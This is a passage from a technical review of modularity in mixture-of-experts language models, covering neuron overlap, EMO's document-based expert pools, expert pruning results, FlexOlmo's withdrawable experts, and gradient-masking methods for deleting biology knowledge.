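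For each group of text, the researchers selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer, which is 6,144 of 98,304 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Two random selections of this size would share 6.25% of their neurons on average. The table gives the actual overlap, in per cent, between documents from the same group and between different groups. The last two columns use only the few tokens that occur in every group.

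| Model | Same group | Different groups | Same group, common tokens | Different groups, common tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 66.1 | 16.3 | 71.7 | 28.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.2 | 19.5 | 72.7 | 30.5 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.4 | 19.3 | 72.8 | 30.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 69.7 | 18.7 | 75.0 | 33.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 57.8 | 15.2 | 73.6 | 36.3 |
| OLMoE | 74.3 | 23.7 | 85.7 | 48.2 |

The overlap in neurons was 58–74% within groups and 15–24% between them. Routing alone can't explain the gap, because if each expert's neurons kept the same order of importance for every kind of text, different groups would have shared 29–49% of their neurons. Even when two kinds of text used the same expert, they tended to rely on different neurons inside it.

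These neurons were spread unevenly across the experts, but were not confined to a few. For a typical group of text, the 10% of experts with the most selected neurons held 42–74% of them. Zhou and colleagues then looked at the neurons they had selected for only one group. For a given group, 13–23% of experts had a disproportionate number of these neurons, and together those experts held 66–83% of them.

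The router also tended to send each kind of text to the experts that contained many of the neurons associated with that text. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts received 40% of the routing for their own group and 14% for the others. The gap was much smaller in Qwen1.5-MoE, at 27% and 23%.

This partly reconciles the two sides. The experts are mixed, so none specialises cleanly in one subject, but the mixtures are uneven enough to produce the preferences that OLMoE's developers reported. The tokens common to every group explain another part of the dispute. When only these tokens were compared, the overlap between different groups rose in every model, so token identity matters. But 74–91% of the gap between same-group and different-group overlap remained, and this must come from context. The test is narrow, since there were only 6 to 11 such tokens.

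It is less clear how much of the division is by subject. The two samples within a group had the same format and came from the same datasets. When the researchers compared free text with multiple-choice questions on the same topic, the overlap averaged 35% over several selection sizes, against 61–67% within one format. The overlap between formats was higher for medicine, at 41–52% in five of the six models. Subject therefore has an effect, but the headline figure of 58–74% also reflects format and source. In every model, different topics also shared more neurons on multiple-choice questions than on free text, which supports the suspicion that exam questions enlarged the Standing Committee.

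Qiu and colleagues' experiments suggest that routing choices become fixed early, but the relative importance of the neurons inside an expert keeps changing after that. Zhou and colleagues ranked OLMoE's neurons and experts by importance at successive points in pre-training. The median correlation between one point and the next was 0.99 for experts and 0.94 for neurons, but between the first and last points the neuron correlation was only 0.34. The ranking of neurons sometimes shifted even when routing hardly changed.

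### Removing and keeping neurons

To test whether the models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues removed the top 10% for one group at a time. Without the code neurons, no model solved more than 0.4% of the problems in two programming tests. With either set of mathematics neurons removed, none scored above 1.1% on GSM8K. Removing a random 10% instead never lowered a score by more than 16 points.

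The models clearly depend on the selected neurons, but this doesn't make those neurons a separable mathematics or code module. The researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched the neurons they had removed, so the results don't show whether other abilities survived. Those abilities seem unlikely to have survived fully, because the removed sets included neurons that other subjects also use. In the slightly smaller sets from the overlap analysis, only 28–40% of neurons were specific to one group.

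They also did the reverse and removed the neurons that mattered least, to make the models smaller. For this, they combined a neuron's scores over eleven kinds of text in one of two ways:

$$S^{L} = \sum_d I(D_d), \qquad S^{D} = \max_d \frac{I(D_d)}{Z(D_d)}$$

where $Z(D_d)$ is the total importance of all neurons in the layer for text $D_d$. The first rule keeps neurons with a large total contribution. The second also protects neurons that matter a lot to just one kind of text. With the first rule, models that kept 75% of their experts' neurons retained 91–98% of their original performance. At 50%, four of the six retained 83–88%, but GLM-4.7-Flash fell to 66% and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 61%. Halving the neurons cut memory use by 36–43%.

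Removing neurons did not always work better than removing whole experts. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, an existing method that deletes half the experts retained 77% of performance. On GLM-4.7-Flash, with 75% kept, the two approaches performed about equally over all 13 tasks. If subjects divided neatly by neuron and not at all by expert, removing neurons should have worked much better than removing experts.

The choice of text used to score the neurons mattered a great deal. When Zhou and colleagues halved Qwen3-30B-A3B using all eleven kinds of text, it solved 0.6% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, down from 87%. When they used only the five kinds of text that require written answers, the halved model solved 63%, but its multiple-choice results fell from above 90% of the original level to 80%.

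## Can part of a mixture-of-experts model work without the rest?

The strictest test of whether part of a model can work alone is to keep only the experts that matter most for one subject and delete the rest. The cleanest comparison so far is between two models that Wang and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley and the Allen Institute for AI, released in May 2026. EMO was trained with one rule that the other model, an ordinary MoE, was trained without.

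### One pool of experts per document

Earlier systems such as FlexOlmo and Branch-Train-MiX made experts specialise by training each one on a domain that people had chosen. EMO uses the boundaries between documents instead, on the assumption that the tokens of one document usually share a subject. During training, an MoE layer handles each document in four steps:

1. The router calculates its usual probability $p_t(i)$ for every token $t$ and expert $i$.
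2. It averages these probabilities over all $T$ tokens of the document. The $d$ experts with the highest averages become the document's pool, $\mathcal{D}$.
3. For every token, it sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero and scales up the others until they add up to one.
4. Each token goes to the $k$ experts in the pool with the highest probabilities. A shared expert also runs on every token.

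In symbols, the second and third steps are

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{top-}d\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right), \qquad \hat{p}_t(i) = \frac{p_t(i)}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{D}} p_t(j)} \ \text{ for } i \in \mathcal{D}$$

Suppose a layer has six experts, two of them active per token, and a document has three tokens. The pool size $d$ is 3.

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 | Expert 6 |
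|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "patient" | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "dose" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Experts 1, 2 and 5 have the highest averages, so they form the pool. "Patient" and "dose" go to experts 1 and 2, as they would in an ordinary MoE. An ordinary MoE would send "the" to experts 4 and 6, which might handle articles in every kind of text, but they are outside the pool. Rescaling the remaining probabilities for "the" gives 0.30, 0.45 and 0.24 for experts 1, 2 and 5, so it goes to experts 2 and 1.

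The rule therefore brings medical words together and also makes experts 1 and 2 learn to process "the" in medical text, because the experts that specialize in articles are no longer available. A group of experts that has learned both the vocabulary and the grammar of a subject has a chance of working alone.

The pool depends on the whole document, including words after the token being processed. The full text is available during training but not while the model is generating text, so anyone who wants to run part of EMO chooses a fixed set of experts in advance.

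A model trained with a single pool size adapted to that size. In a shorter training run of 130 billion tokens, with $d$ fixed at 32, it scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore draw $d$ at random for each document, from 8 (the number of experts per token) to 127 (all the experts the router can choose). This raised the scores to 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them. When $d$ is 127, the rule has no effect, and only about a fifth of documents get a pool of 32 or fewer.

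### EMO and its ordinary twin

Both models have 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active per token, and 128 experts per layer, including one shared expert. Each was trained on 1 trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion while the learning rate fell.

To build a version for physics, for example, the researchers ran sample physics questions through a model, ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing probability, and deleted all but the top ones. They did the same for 16 subject areas of MMLU, 13 areas of the harder MMLU-Pro, and GSM8K. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without further training. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and about 10% on MMLU-Pro.

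| Experts kept | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, EMO | MMLU-Pro, ordinary | MMLU-Pro, EMO | GSM8K, ordinary | GSM8K, EMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.8 | 19.3 | 18.5 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 42.5 | 16.8 | 18.2 | 4.9 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 41.4 | 13.2 | 17.6 | 2.4 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 9.5 | 16.6 | 2.3 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 |

Wang and colleagues report that EMO loses about 1 point with a quarter of its experts (32) and 3 points with an eighth (16), while the ordinary model loses about 10 and 15. These figures understate the losses on multiple-choice tests, because guessing alone would score 25% on MMLU. EMO's full model scores 17.8 points above guessing and its 16-expert versions score 14.9 above, so they keep 84% of that margin. The ordinary model keeps a third of its margin with 32 experts and none with 16.

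Even after fine-tuning on the subject, the ordinary model's 32-expert versions scored 34.2% on MMLU, against 41.7% for EMO's. A more sophisticated way of choosing experts helped the ordinary model when many experts were kept, but its scores still fell steeply as more were removed. For EMO, one sample question preceded by a few worked examples was enough to choose a set of experts about as good as one chosen with hundreds of questions.

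The ordinary comparison model also seems to have used global load balancing, which Qiu and colleagues found makes experts divide more clearly by subject. If it did, that division was not enough for a small group of experts to work without the others.

The researchers also trained an MoE that had only 32 experts from the start. In the 130-billion-token run, it scored 37.1% on MMLU and 15.5% on GSM8K after fine-tuning, while EMO's 32-expert versions scored 38.5% and 14.3%. A part cut out of EMO is roughly as good as a model trained at that size.

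The small MoE's one advantage is that it handles every subject with the same 32 experts. In MMLU's catch-all "other" category, which the averages above leave out, EMO fell from 52.2% with all its experts to 39.8% with 32, while the small MoE reached 50.1%. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall as evidence that EMO's abilities are localised. That is reasonable, but localisation also means that a part of EMO is useful mainly to someone who knows in advance what the questions will be about.

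### From prepositions to subjects

To see what the experts had learned, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of 12,000 documents and sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. A language model then labeled each cluster. In the ordinary MoE, the largest clusters had labels such as "prepositions", "coordinating conjunctions" and "copula verbs" (forms of "to be"). EMO's had labels such as "health, medical & wellness", "news reporting" and "U.S. politics & elections". EMO still had a few clusters that weren't based on topics, including one for the ends of sentences and paragraphs, and the ordinary MoE had a cluster for source code.

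Wang and colleagues give the example of an article about health. In EMO, almost all its tokens fall into the health cluster, whereas in the ordinary model the most common cluster is for possessives and definite articles, such as "your" and "the", which appear in texts on any subject.

Part of this change follows directly from EMO's training rule, which makes all the tokens of a document use the same pool. But no rule makes two health articles by different writers use similar pools. The researchers checked this with 20 million web documents that other researchers had sorted into 24 topics, averaging the routing for each topic and comparing the topics in pairs. For most pairs, the cosine similarity was above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO, and related topics had more similar routing than unrelated ones. In the early layers of both models, routing differed little by topic.

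These experiments test whether a part can be used without the rest, not whether it can be removed without harming the rest. Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts for gambling or adult content in a product for children, or restrict access to biomedical ones. For such a restriction to work, deleting the biomedical experts would have to destroy biomedical skill and leave other skills, such as chemistry and statistics, intact. Their tests of small subsets don't show whether it would, because a skill that survives in a group of 16 experts might also survive in the other 112.

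### Why the document matters

EMO was not the first attempt to make modules form without labels. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, argued that modularity could emerge from ordinary, unsorted text if the training loss encouraged it. Their model divides both the feed-forward and the attention parts into modules. During pre-training, it minimises

$$L_{\text{MI}} = -H(m) + \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} H(m \mid x)$$

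where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of tokens in a batch. $H(m)$ is the entropy of module use over the whole batch, which is highest when all modules do equal work. $H(m \mid x)$ is the entropy for a single token, which is lowest when the router is certain about one module. The loss thus rewards an even load overall and a definite choice for each token.

Shen and colleagues then reversed the first part during fine-tuning. They used a second loss that minimised $H(m)$ to concentrate the work for one task in a few modules, and deleted the modules the model seldom used. They reported that this did not reduce performance, but compared their model only with dense ones. Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found that it did no better than ordinary MoEs and got much worse when it kept fewer than 40% of its experts. They say this agrees with ModuleFormer's own published results.

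The formula suggests a reason. Suppose that a layer has four modules, that every token uses one of them with certainty, and that each module gets a quarter of the batch's tokens. The loss is then $-\log 4$, its lowest possible value, whether all the words of a health article go to one module or are scattered over all four. The loss contains no term that connects one token with the next, but EMO's rule does connect them.

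### Adding the rule late

The researchers also took the ordinary model after its first trillion tokens and applied the document rule only during the last 50 billion. The table gives the MMLU scores without fine-tuning.

| Experts kept | Never used the rule | Rule for the last 50 billion tokens | Rule throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4 | 42.3 | 42.8 |
| 64 | 39.4 | 41.3 | 42.5 |
| 32 | 30.8 | 38.8 | 41.4 |
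| 16 | 24.6 | 35.4 | 39.9 |
| 8 | 22.7 | 32.1 | 36.1 |

Wang and colleagues stress that training with the rule from the start works best, but the result of adding it late is arguably more surprising. Using the rule for less than 5% of the training closed 70–75% of the gap at 32 experts and below. Qiu and colleagues had found that changing load balancing late recovered much less of the benefit of changing it early. The results may differ because EMO's rule excludes experts outright, whereas a penalty only influences the router's choices. If the result holds for larger models, developers could make an existing MoE more modular without retraining it from scratch.

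In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a 32-expert part of EMO separately and put it back in place of the original 32 experts. The full model improved, though not to the level of the part on its own. This is an early sign that people could update a module separately, but it doesn't establish that they could do so without making the model worse at other subjects.

### What the rule costs the full model

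Wang and colleagues say that EMO matches the ordinary MoE when both use all their experts. The two models' scores are close, but EMO scores lower on four of the five sets of tests.

| Tests | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion | Ordinary, 130 billion | EMO, 130 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
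| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

Any one of these gaps could be chance. GSM8K has about 1,300 test problems, so the difference there is about 25 problems. But the ordinary model scores higher on the same four sets in both training runs, so it probably does have a small advantage.

Averaged over the five rows, the ordinary model leads EMO by about one point after 1 trillion tokens. The ordinary model's average rose by 5.9 points between 130 billion and 1 trillion tokens, or about 2 points per doubling. EMO's one-point deficit is therefore equivalent to roughly half a doubling, or training on roughly 30% less text. This estimate is crude because returns usually diminish as training goes on. This loss is small for someone who needs only part of the model, but it gives a developer who always serves the whole model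 a reason to leave the rule out.

### Large models that lose half their experts

Two studies of much larger models seem to contradict the claim that ordinary MoEs fail when they lose experts. In *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025) introduced EASY-EP, the more sophisticated selection method that failed to keep EMO's ordinary counterpart working after it lost experts. They applied it to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters and 256 experts per layer, and to DeepSeek-V3-0324, which has the same design.

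For each domain, they took 25 sample questions with the model's own answers and gave every expert a score:

$$I_i = \sum_{t} g_{i,t}\,\|e_{i,t}\|\,\big(1-\cos(h_t,\tilde{h}_t)\big)$$

Here $g_{i,t}$ is the expert's routing weight on token $t$, $\|e_{i,t}\|$ is the size of its output, and $h_t$ and $\tilde{h}_t$ are the token's hidden states before and after the experts' contribution. An expert scores highly if it often makes a large contribution to tokens that the layer changes a lot. The table gives average scores on eight tests covering mathematics, code, science, medicine, finance and computer use.

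| Experts kept per layer | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-0324 |
|---|---|---|
| 256 (all) | 67.2 | 54.1 |
| 128, chosen for each domain | 66.6 | 54.1 |
| 128, one set for all domains | 61.5 | 54.9 |
| 128, chosen at random | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| 64, chosen for each domain | 45.2 | 49.2 |

With half as many experts, DeepSeek-R1 could also run on one eight-GPU machine instead of two, and it produced three times as much text with the same amount of hardware.

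*REAP the Experts* (Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company Cerebras, uses a similar method. It scores each expert by the average of $g\,\|e\|$ over only the tokens that reach it. Suppose one expert handles 100 tokens with a weighted output of 1 each, and another handles 5 tokens with a weighted output of 4 each. The first has the larger total, 100 against 20, but REAP ranks the second higher because its average is 4 against 1. A rarely used specialist can therefore survive. The table shows the results of deleting half the experts, with no training afterwards.

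| Model (total parameters) | Code | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (31 billion) | 55.8 → 54.1 | 72.1 → 50.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air (107 billion) | 58.0 → 51.5 | 74.7 → 55.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B (480 billion) | 63.6 → 61.9 | 75.0 → 69.2 |
| Kimi-K2 (1,026 billion) | 63.1 → 62.4 | 78.0 → 64.3 |

Lasby and colleagues call the two largest models' results on code "near-lossless", but the losses elsewhere were larger. Kimi-K2's score for using tools over several turns of a conversation fell from 35.5 to 16.4.

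### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how many experts the researchers kept. EMO's ordinary counterpart lost only 3 points on MMLU with half of its experts. It collapsed with a quarter or fewer, which Lasby and colleagues did not test. DeepSeek-R1 also deteriorated with a quarter of its experts, losing a third of its average score. Its score on a mathematics competition fell only from 77.1 to 72.8, but its score on medical licensing questions fell from 92.7 to 26.6.

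The choice of tasks explains another part. Qwen3-30B-A3B matches EMO in both total and active experts per layer. Removing half of its experts lowered its score by less than 2 points on code but by 22 on multiple-choice questions, so whether the model seems to have experts to spare depends on which of the two is tested. Zhou and colleagues found the same split when they pruned neurons inside that model's experts.

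The text used to select the experts also affects what the model can still do. When Dong and colleagues selected half of DeepSeek-R1's experts with general web text, the model solved none of the competition mathematics or programming problems. When Lasby and colleagues selected experts with web text, code scores also collapsed, while multiple-choice scores improved slightly.

Model size probably also matters, but nobody has isolated its effect. A quarter of DeepSeek-R1 still has over 150 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as all of EMO, and may have more room for everything a test requires. In the REAP results, the two largest models lost less on multiple-choice questions than the two smaller ones. But Kimi-K2 lost more than Qwen3-Coder, which is half its size, and the researchers used more varied text to select experts in the largest models. Size also can't easily explain why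 EMO's twin fell from 13.9% to 4.9% on GSM8K with half its experts. Perhaps a skill the model has barely learned is easier to destroy.

### Spare experts and separable ones

Even if pruning doesn't hurt a model's performance, the model may not have modules. If half the experts are redundant, deleting them preserves every skill without separating one skill from another. This seems to be the case for DeepSeek-V3-0324 on the eight tests, since a single set of 128 experts did as well as the full model on all of them together.

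DeepSeek-R1 gives better evidence of separable parts, because experts it needs for mathematics and medicine can be removed with little effect on code. With only the half of its experts selected for coding, the model's score fell slightly on code, from 63.3 to 61.1, but dropped from 77.1 to 38.0 on mathematics and from 92.7 to 41.8 on medicine.

Dong and colleagues also directly tested removing experts. For each of mathematics, code and science, they listed the 128 experts per layer with the highest total routing weight, then deleted those that appeared on only one list.

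| Experts deleted | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics only | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Science only | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Code only | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Deleting a subject's experts mainly harmed performance on that subject. This is a double dissociation for every pair of subjects, in a model that had no rule to produce one, and it is the best evidence in these studies for organic separability. The table has no control with equally many random experts deleted, but random deletions would be unlikely to harm a different subject each time. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so changes of a couple of points on it mean little.

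The damage was also limited, because the model still scored 67 without its mathematics-only experts. Most of its mathematical ability must therefore depend on experts that it also uses heavily for science or code. Most of these results would fit a model with a large common core and specialists around it. Half of a large model would have room for the core and one subject's specialists, while a quarter might not. This structure would also fit the Standing Committee that Wang, Xu and colleagues found, and the frontier model in which removing most families of experts had no selective effect. EMO's rule may work by making each pool learn its own version of the core, though nobody has yet tested that explanation. If it is right, it would help to explain why the rule makes the full model only slightly worse.

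### Does EMO support the forecast?

The ordinary model compared with EMO is evidence against the strong form of the forecast. It had the same data, experts and sparsity as EMO but did not develop small groups of experts that could work alone, so sparsity was not enough at this size. If EMO's rule does make the full model slightly worse, the usual incentives would not lead developers to add it.

EMO's result partly supports people who expect modules to organise themselves. Nobody labelled the training text or decided that there should be a group of experts for health, and the groups that formed make sense to people. But EMO's rule encouraged modularity rather than leaving it to emerge on its own, and the rule relied on writers' tendency to keep a document to one subject. Chat logs that wandered from tax returns to recipes would provide a much weaker signal.

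The forecast could still prove right if larger ordinary models need the rule less. DeepSeek-R1's selective losses hint that they might. To confirm it, researchers would have to train a matched pair like EMO and its twin at several hundred billion parameters. The ordinary model would then have to keep its scores on both factual questions and code with only an eighth of its experts. That looks unlikely given DeepSeek-R1's results in medicine with a quarter of its experts.

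## What do hand-designed modules add, and what do they cost?

EMO's document rule causes groups of experts to form, but nobody knows which group will handle medicine until training is over. This doesn't help a hospital that wants the right to withdraw its records from a model, because the hospital needs to know exactly which weights learned from them. Engineers can meet that need by fixing the boundaries between modules before training starts.

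### Separate teams and restricted data

Dean's proposal that separate teams train modules for a larger model has practical advantages besides parallel work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he said that developers now choose one mixture of data for the whole model, so adding text in more languages may mean leaving out some code. With modules, each team could choose its own data, and developers could upgrade one part without throwing out the rest. Google could also restrict who uses each module. Dean's examples were an employees-only module trained on internal data and a module trained on YouTube data that Google may use only inside YouTube. Shazeer added the example of a personal module for one user's private data.

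Shazeer also gave a reason against it. Researchers make rapid progress through controlled experiments, and it is often best to compare two complete training runs from scratch. Dean replied that they could freeze a model and compare two versions of one module inside it. Shazeer agreed that this might make research much cheaper, but it would mislead them if the best module for today's model is not the best one for the next.

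Microsoft Research's *Toward modular models* (2024) lists similar benefits, such as deleting a module whose training data is found to include copyrighted text, but describes them as possibilities that still need validation. It also draws on a survey of 29 methods for combining separately trained experts. Some of these methods require the experts' owners to share their data, which removes the privacy benefit.

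Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, kept the training separate but not the data. They started from Llama-2 7B, a dense Meta model with seven billion parameters, and built an MoE in three steps:

1. Make three copies of the model.
2. Train one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on Wikipedia, with no communication between them.
3. In each layer, turn the feed-forward parts of the three copies and the original into four experts. Average the attention weights, add a router that picks two experts per token, and train the combined model on all the data.

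The main comparison is with sparse upcycling, in which the four experts start as identical copies and train together. The average in the table weights 12 tests equally.

| Model | Mathematics | Code | World knowledge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, no further training | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 40.7 |
| Dense model, same data | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 44.5 |
| Sparse upcycling, same data | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 46.3 |
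| Sparse upcycling, similar compute | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 47.9 |

With the same data, the jointly trained experts were slightly better at mathematics and code, and much worse at world knowledge. With similar compute, they were only 0.6 points behind the separately trained experts on average. The clearest advantage of separate training was speed. Because the copies didn't have to synchronize with one another, Branch-Train-MiX trained on 533 billion tokens with slightly less compute than sparse upcycling needed for 252 billion.

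### Experts that an owner can withdraw

The last step of Branch-Train-MiX requires all the data in one place, which rules out the hospital. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removes that requirement. Each data owner downloads the same public model and builds a two-expert MoE from it. Both experts start as copies of the public feed-forward layers. The owner freezes one of them, along with the attention layers, and trains the other on private data, so the private expert learns to work alongside the public one. Because every owner uses the same public expert, the private experts also work reasonably well together without joint training.

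The router needs no joint training either. Each owner trains only the router weights for its own expert, $r_i$, and the developers combine them. These weights start as an average of numerical summaries of the owner's documents. During training, a private expert competes only with the public one, so in the combined model too many private experts might win the same token. Shi and colleagues therefore give each a negative bias $b_i$, and a private expert beats the public one only if

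$$r_i \cdot x + b_i > r_{\text{pub}} \cdot x$$

Suppose a token scores 1.0 for the public expert, 1.6 for mathematics and 1.3 for news, and both biases are −0.5. The mathematics expert still scores highest, at 1.1, but the news expert falls to 0.8, below the public expert.

An owner can withdraw by having their expert and its router weights deleted. No other weights were trained on the private data, so deleting these removes the data's influence. This guarantee is slightly weaker if the developers take the optional last step of adjusting the whole router on public documents that resemble each owner's data.

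The table shows results for four experts (public text, mathematics, code and educational text). BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The average covers eight groups of tests.

| Model | MMLU | BBH | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 57.0 | 35.6 | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| FlexOlmo | 59.9 | 47.1 | 50.7 | 17.3 | 47.8 |
| Joint MoE, same compute, half the data | 57.8 | 48.6 | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
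| Joint MoE, twice the compute, all the data | 63.1 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo beat the joint model that had the same compute, but lost by 3.7 points to the one that saw all the data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of separation, because the first joint model had less data and the second had more compute. The code scores are more worrying, because a whole model an owner had trained on code alone scored 22.4, so combining the experts lost some of the skill. Training the private experts beside the frozen public one matters a great deal. Without it, and without the optional router step, the average was 38.8 instead of 46.7.

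Shi and colleagues then combined eight experts, which raised the public model's average on a larger set of tests from 42.4 to 52.4, a relative gain of 24%, though the paper's abstract gives 41%. When they removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks. Further training a whole model on news lowered its average to 32.5, because it forgot much of what it had known. So the modules protect general skills from specialised training, and an owner can withdraw one with little effect on the others.

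FlexOlmo does not keep training data completely private. Shi and colleagues gave models the openings of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and tried to get the models to reproduce the rest. They recovered 0.7% of the documents from FlexOlmo and 0.1% from the public model, which was not trained on them. They recommend that owners of sensitive data use a training method with a formal privacy guarantee.

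### Knowledge placed where it can be deleted

A developer may want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, such as how to make a biological weapon. The obvious method is data filtering, which leaves dangerous texts out of the training data. But filters miss some of these texts, and a capable model may learn a lot from a few of them.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the model train on such texts but steered what it learned into a chosen region, which they later deleted. They did this by replacing a neuron's activation $a$ with

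$$\tilde{a} = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a)$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but blocks the training signal. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the network's output doesn't change. If $m$ is 1, the training signal passes through the neuron as usual, and if $m$ is 0, it stops there. By choosing $m$ separately for each neuron and each text, a developer controls which region learns from which text.

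In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove its ability to predict stories about forests and trees. When some of these stories had no label, gradient routing removed more than filtering did. They attribute this to "absorption", in which the labelled stories create features in the chosen region that also help predict unlabelled forest stories, so training does less to build the same features elsewhere in the network. A more rigid design, with one expert for labelled forest stories and another for everything else, was no use unless every forest story had a label, because the second expert learned from the unlabelled ones.

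The method damaged general performance. In a model with 700 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues steered 20 words and word pieces related to virology, such as "RNA" and "vaccine", into a small group of neurons. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. The increase was larger on biology only after they repaired the model with some general training. The loss was then 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above it on general text, even though they had also retrained the model briefly on two biology examples. The region was therefore not separable when it was deleted, because other parts of the network had come to rely on it.

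Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tackled this reliance directly. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer for biology. Their method, selective gradient masking, treats three kinds of text differently:

- Articles labelled as biology update only the reserved weights. The model calculates the gradients for all its weights and discards the others.
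- A tenth of the remaining articles run with the reserved weights set to zero, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- All other articles train the whole model in the usual way.

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero permanently. To measure the effect, they fitted a scaling law, $\ell = \alpha C^{-\beta}$, which relates an ordinary model's loss $\ell$ to its training compute $C$. From this they calculated how much compute, $C_{\text{eq}}$, an ordinary model would need to reach the altered model's loss:

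$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C}, \qquad C_{\text{eq}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\ell}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would do as well with 62% of the compute. Small differences in loss can produce large penalties. If $\beta$ were 0.1, for example, a 5% higher loss would mean a 39% penalty. In the table, the weak filter leaves out biology articles, and the strict filter also leaves out medicine, chemistry and the environment. A good method has a high penalty in the first column and low penalties in the other two.

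| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | about 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | about 95% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge, but it also reduced knowledge of neighbouring fields much more than the weak filter did. Some loss in those fields is unavoidable because knowing biology helps with medicine. The filters improved general knowledge because the filtered models were trained on more of the remaining text with the same compute.

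The removal was hard to reverse. Shilov and colleagues retrained each model on a mixture that was half biology. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 350 steps to reach the ordinary model's loss on biology. A model that had biology removed after training, by an existing method called RMU, needed only 50.

Masking seems to leak less as models grow. In another test, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, with a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The remaining weights learned only as much Spanish from the 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but these models are tiny and none is an MoE.

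Masking can also weaken the full model, which matters to anyone who wants both versions, perhaps a safe one for the public and a full one for medical researchers. The full Wikipedia model never became good at biology because its biology articles could update only the reserved weights, and its biology penalty was 85% even before deletion. A looser version let biology text update some shared weights and reserved more neurons. This made the full model much better at biology, with a penalty of 30%, but made the removal less thorough, with a penalty of 88% after deletion.

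### A module for looking things up

Designers can also divide a network by the kind of work each part does. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dean described a Google translation system from 2007 that counted how often every five-word sequence occurred in two trillion words of text and looked the counts up in memory. When Patel asked what AI would look like if hardware had become efficient at moving data instead of at arithmetic, Dean answered that there would be "a lot more lookups into very large memories".

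Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, brought such lookups into an MoE. These researchers, from DeepSeek and Peking University, argue that transformers waste several early layers on assembling familiar phrases and names. Their module, called Engram, retrieves stored information about the phrase instead:

1. It takes the last few tokens, ignoring differences such as capital letters.
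2. Fixed formulas called hash functions turn each short phrase into addresses in large tables. The module reads the list of numbers stored at each address.
3. It compares these numbers with the model's current hidden state, which reflects the wider context, and decides how much of them to use.
4. It adds the result to the hidden state and passes it on to the attention and MoE parts of the layer.

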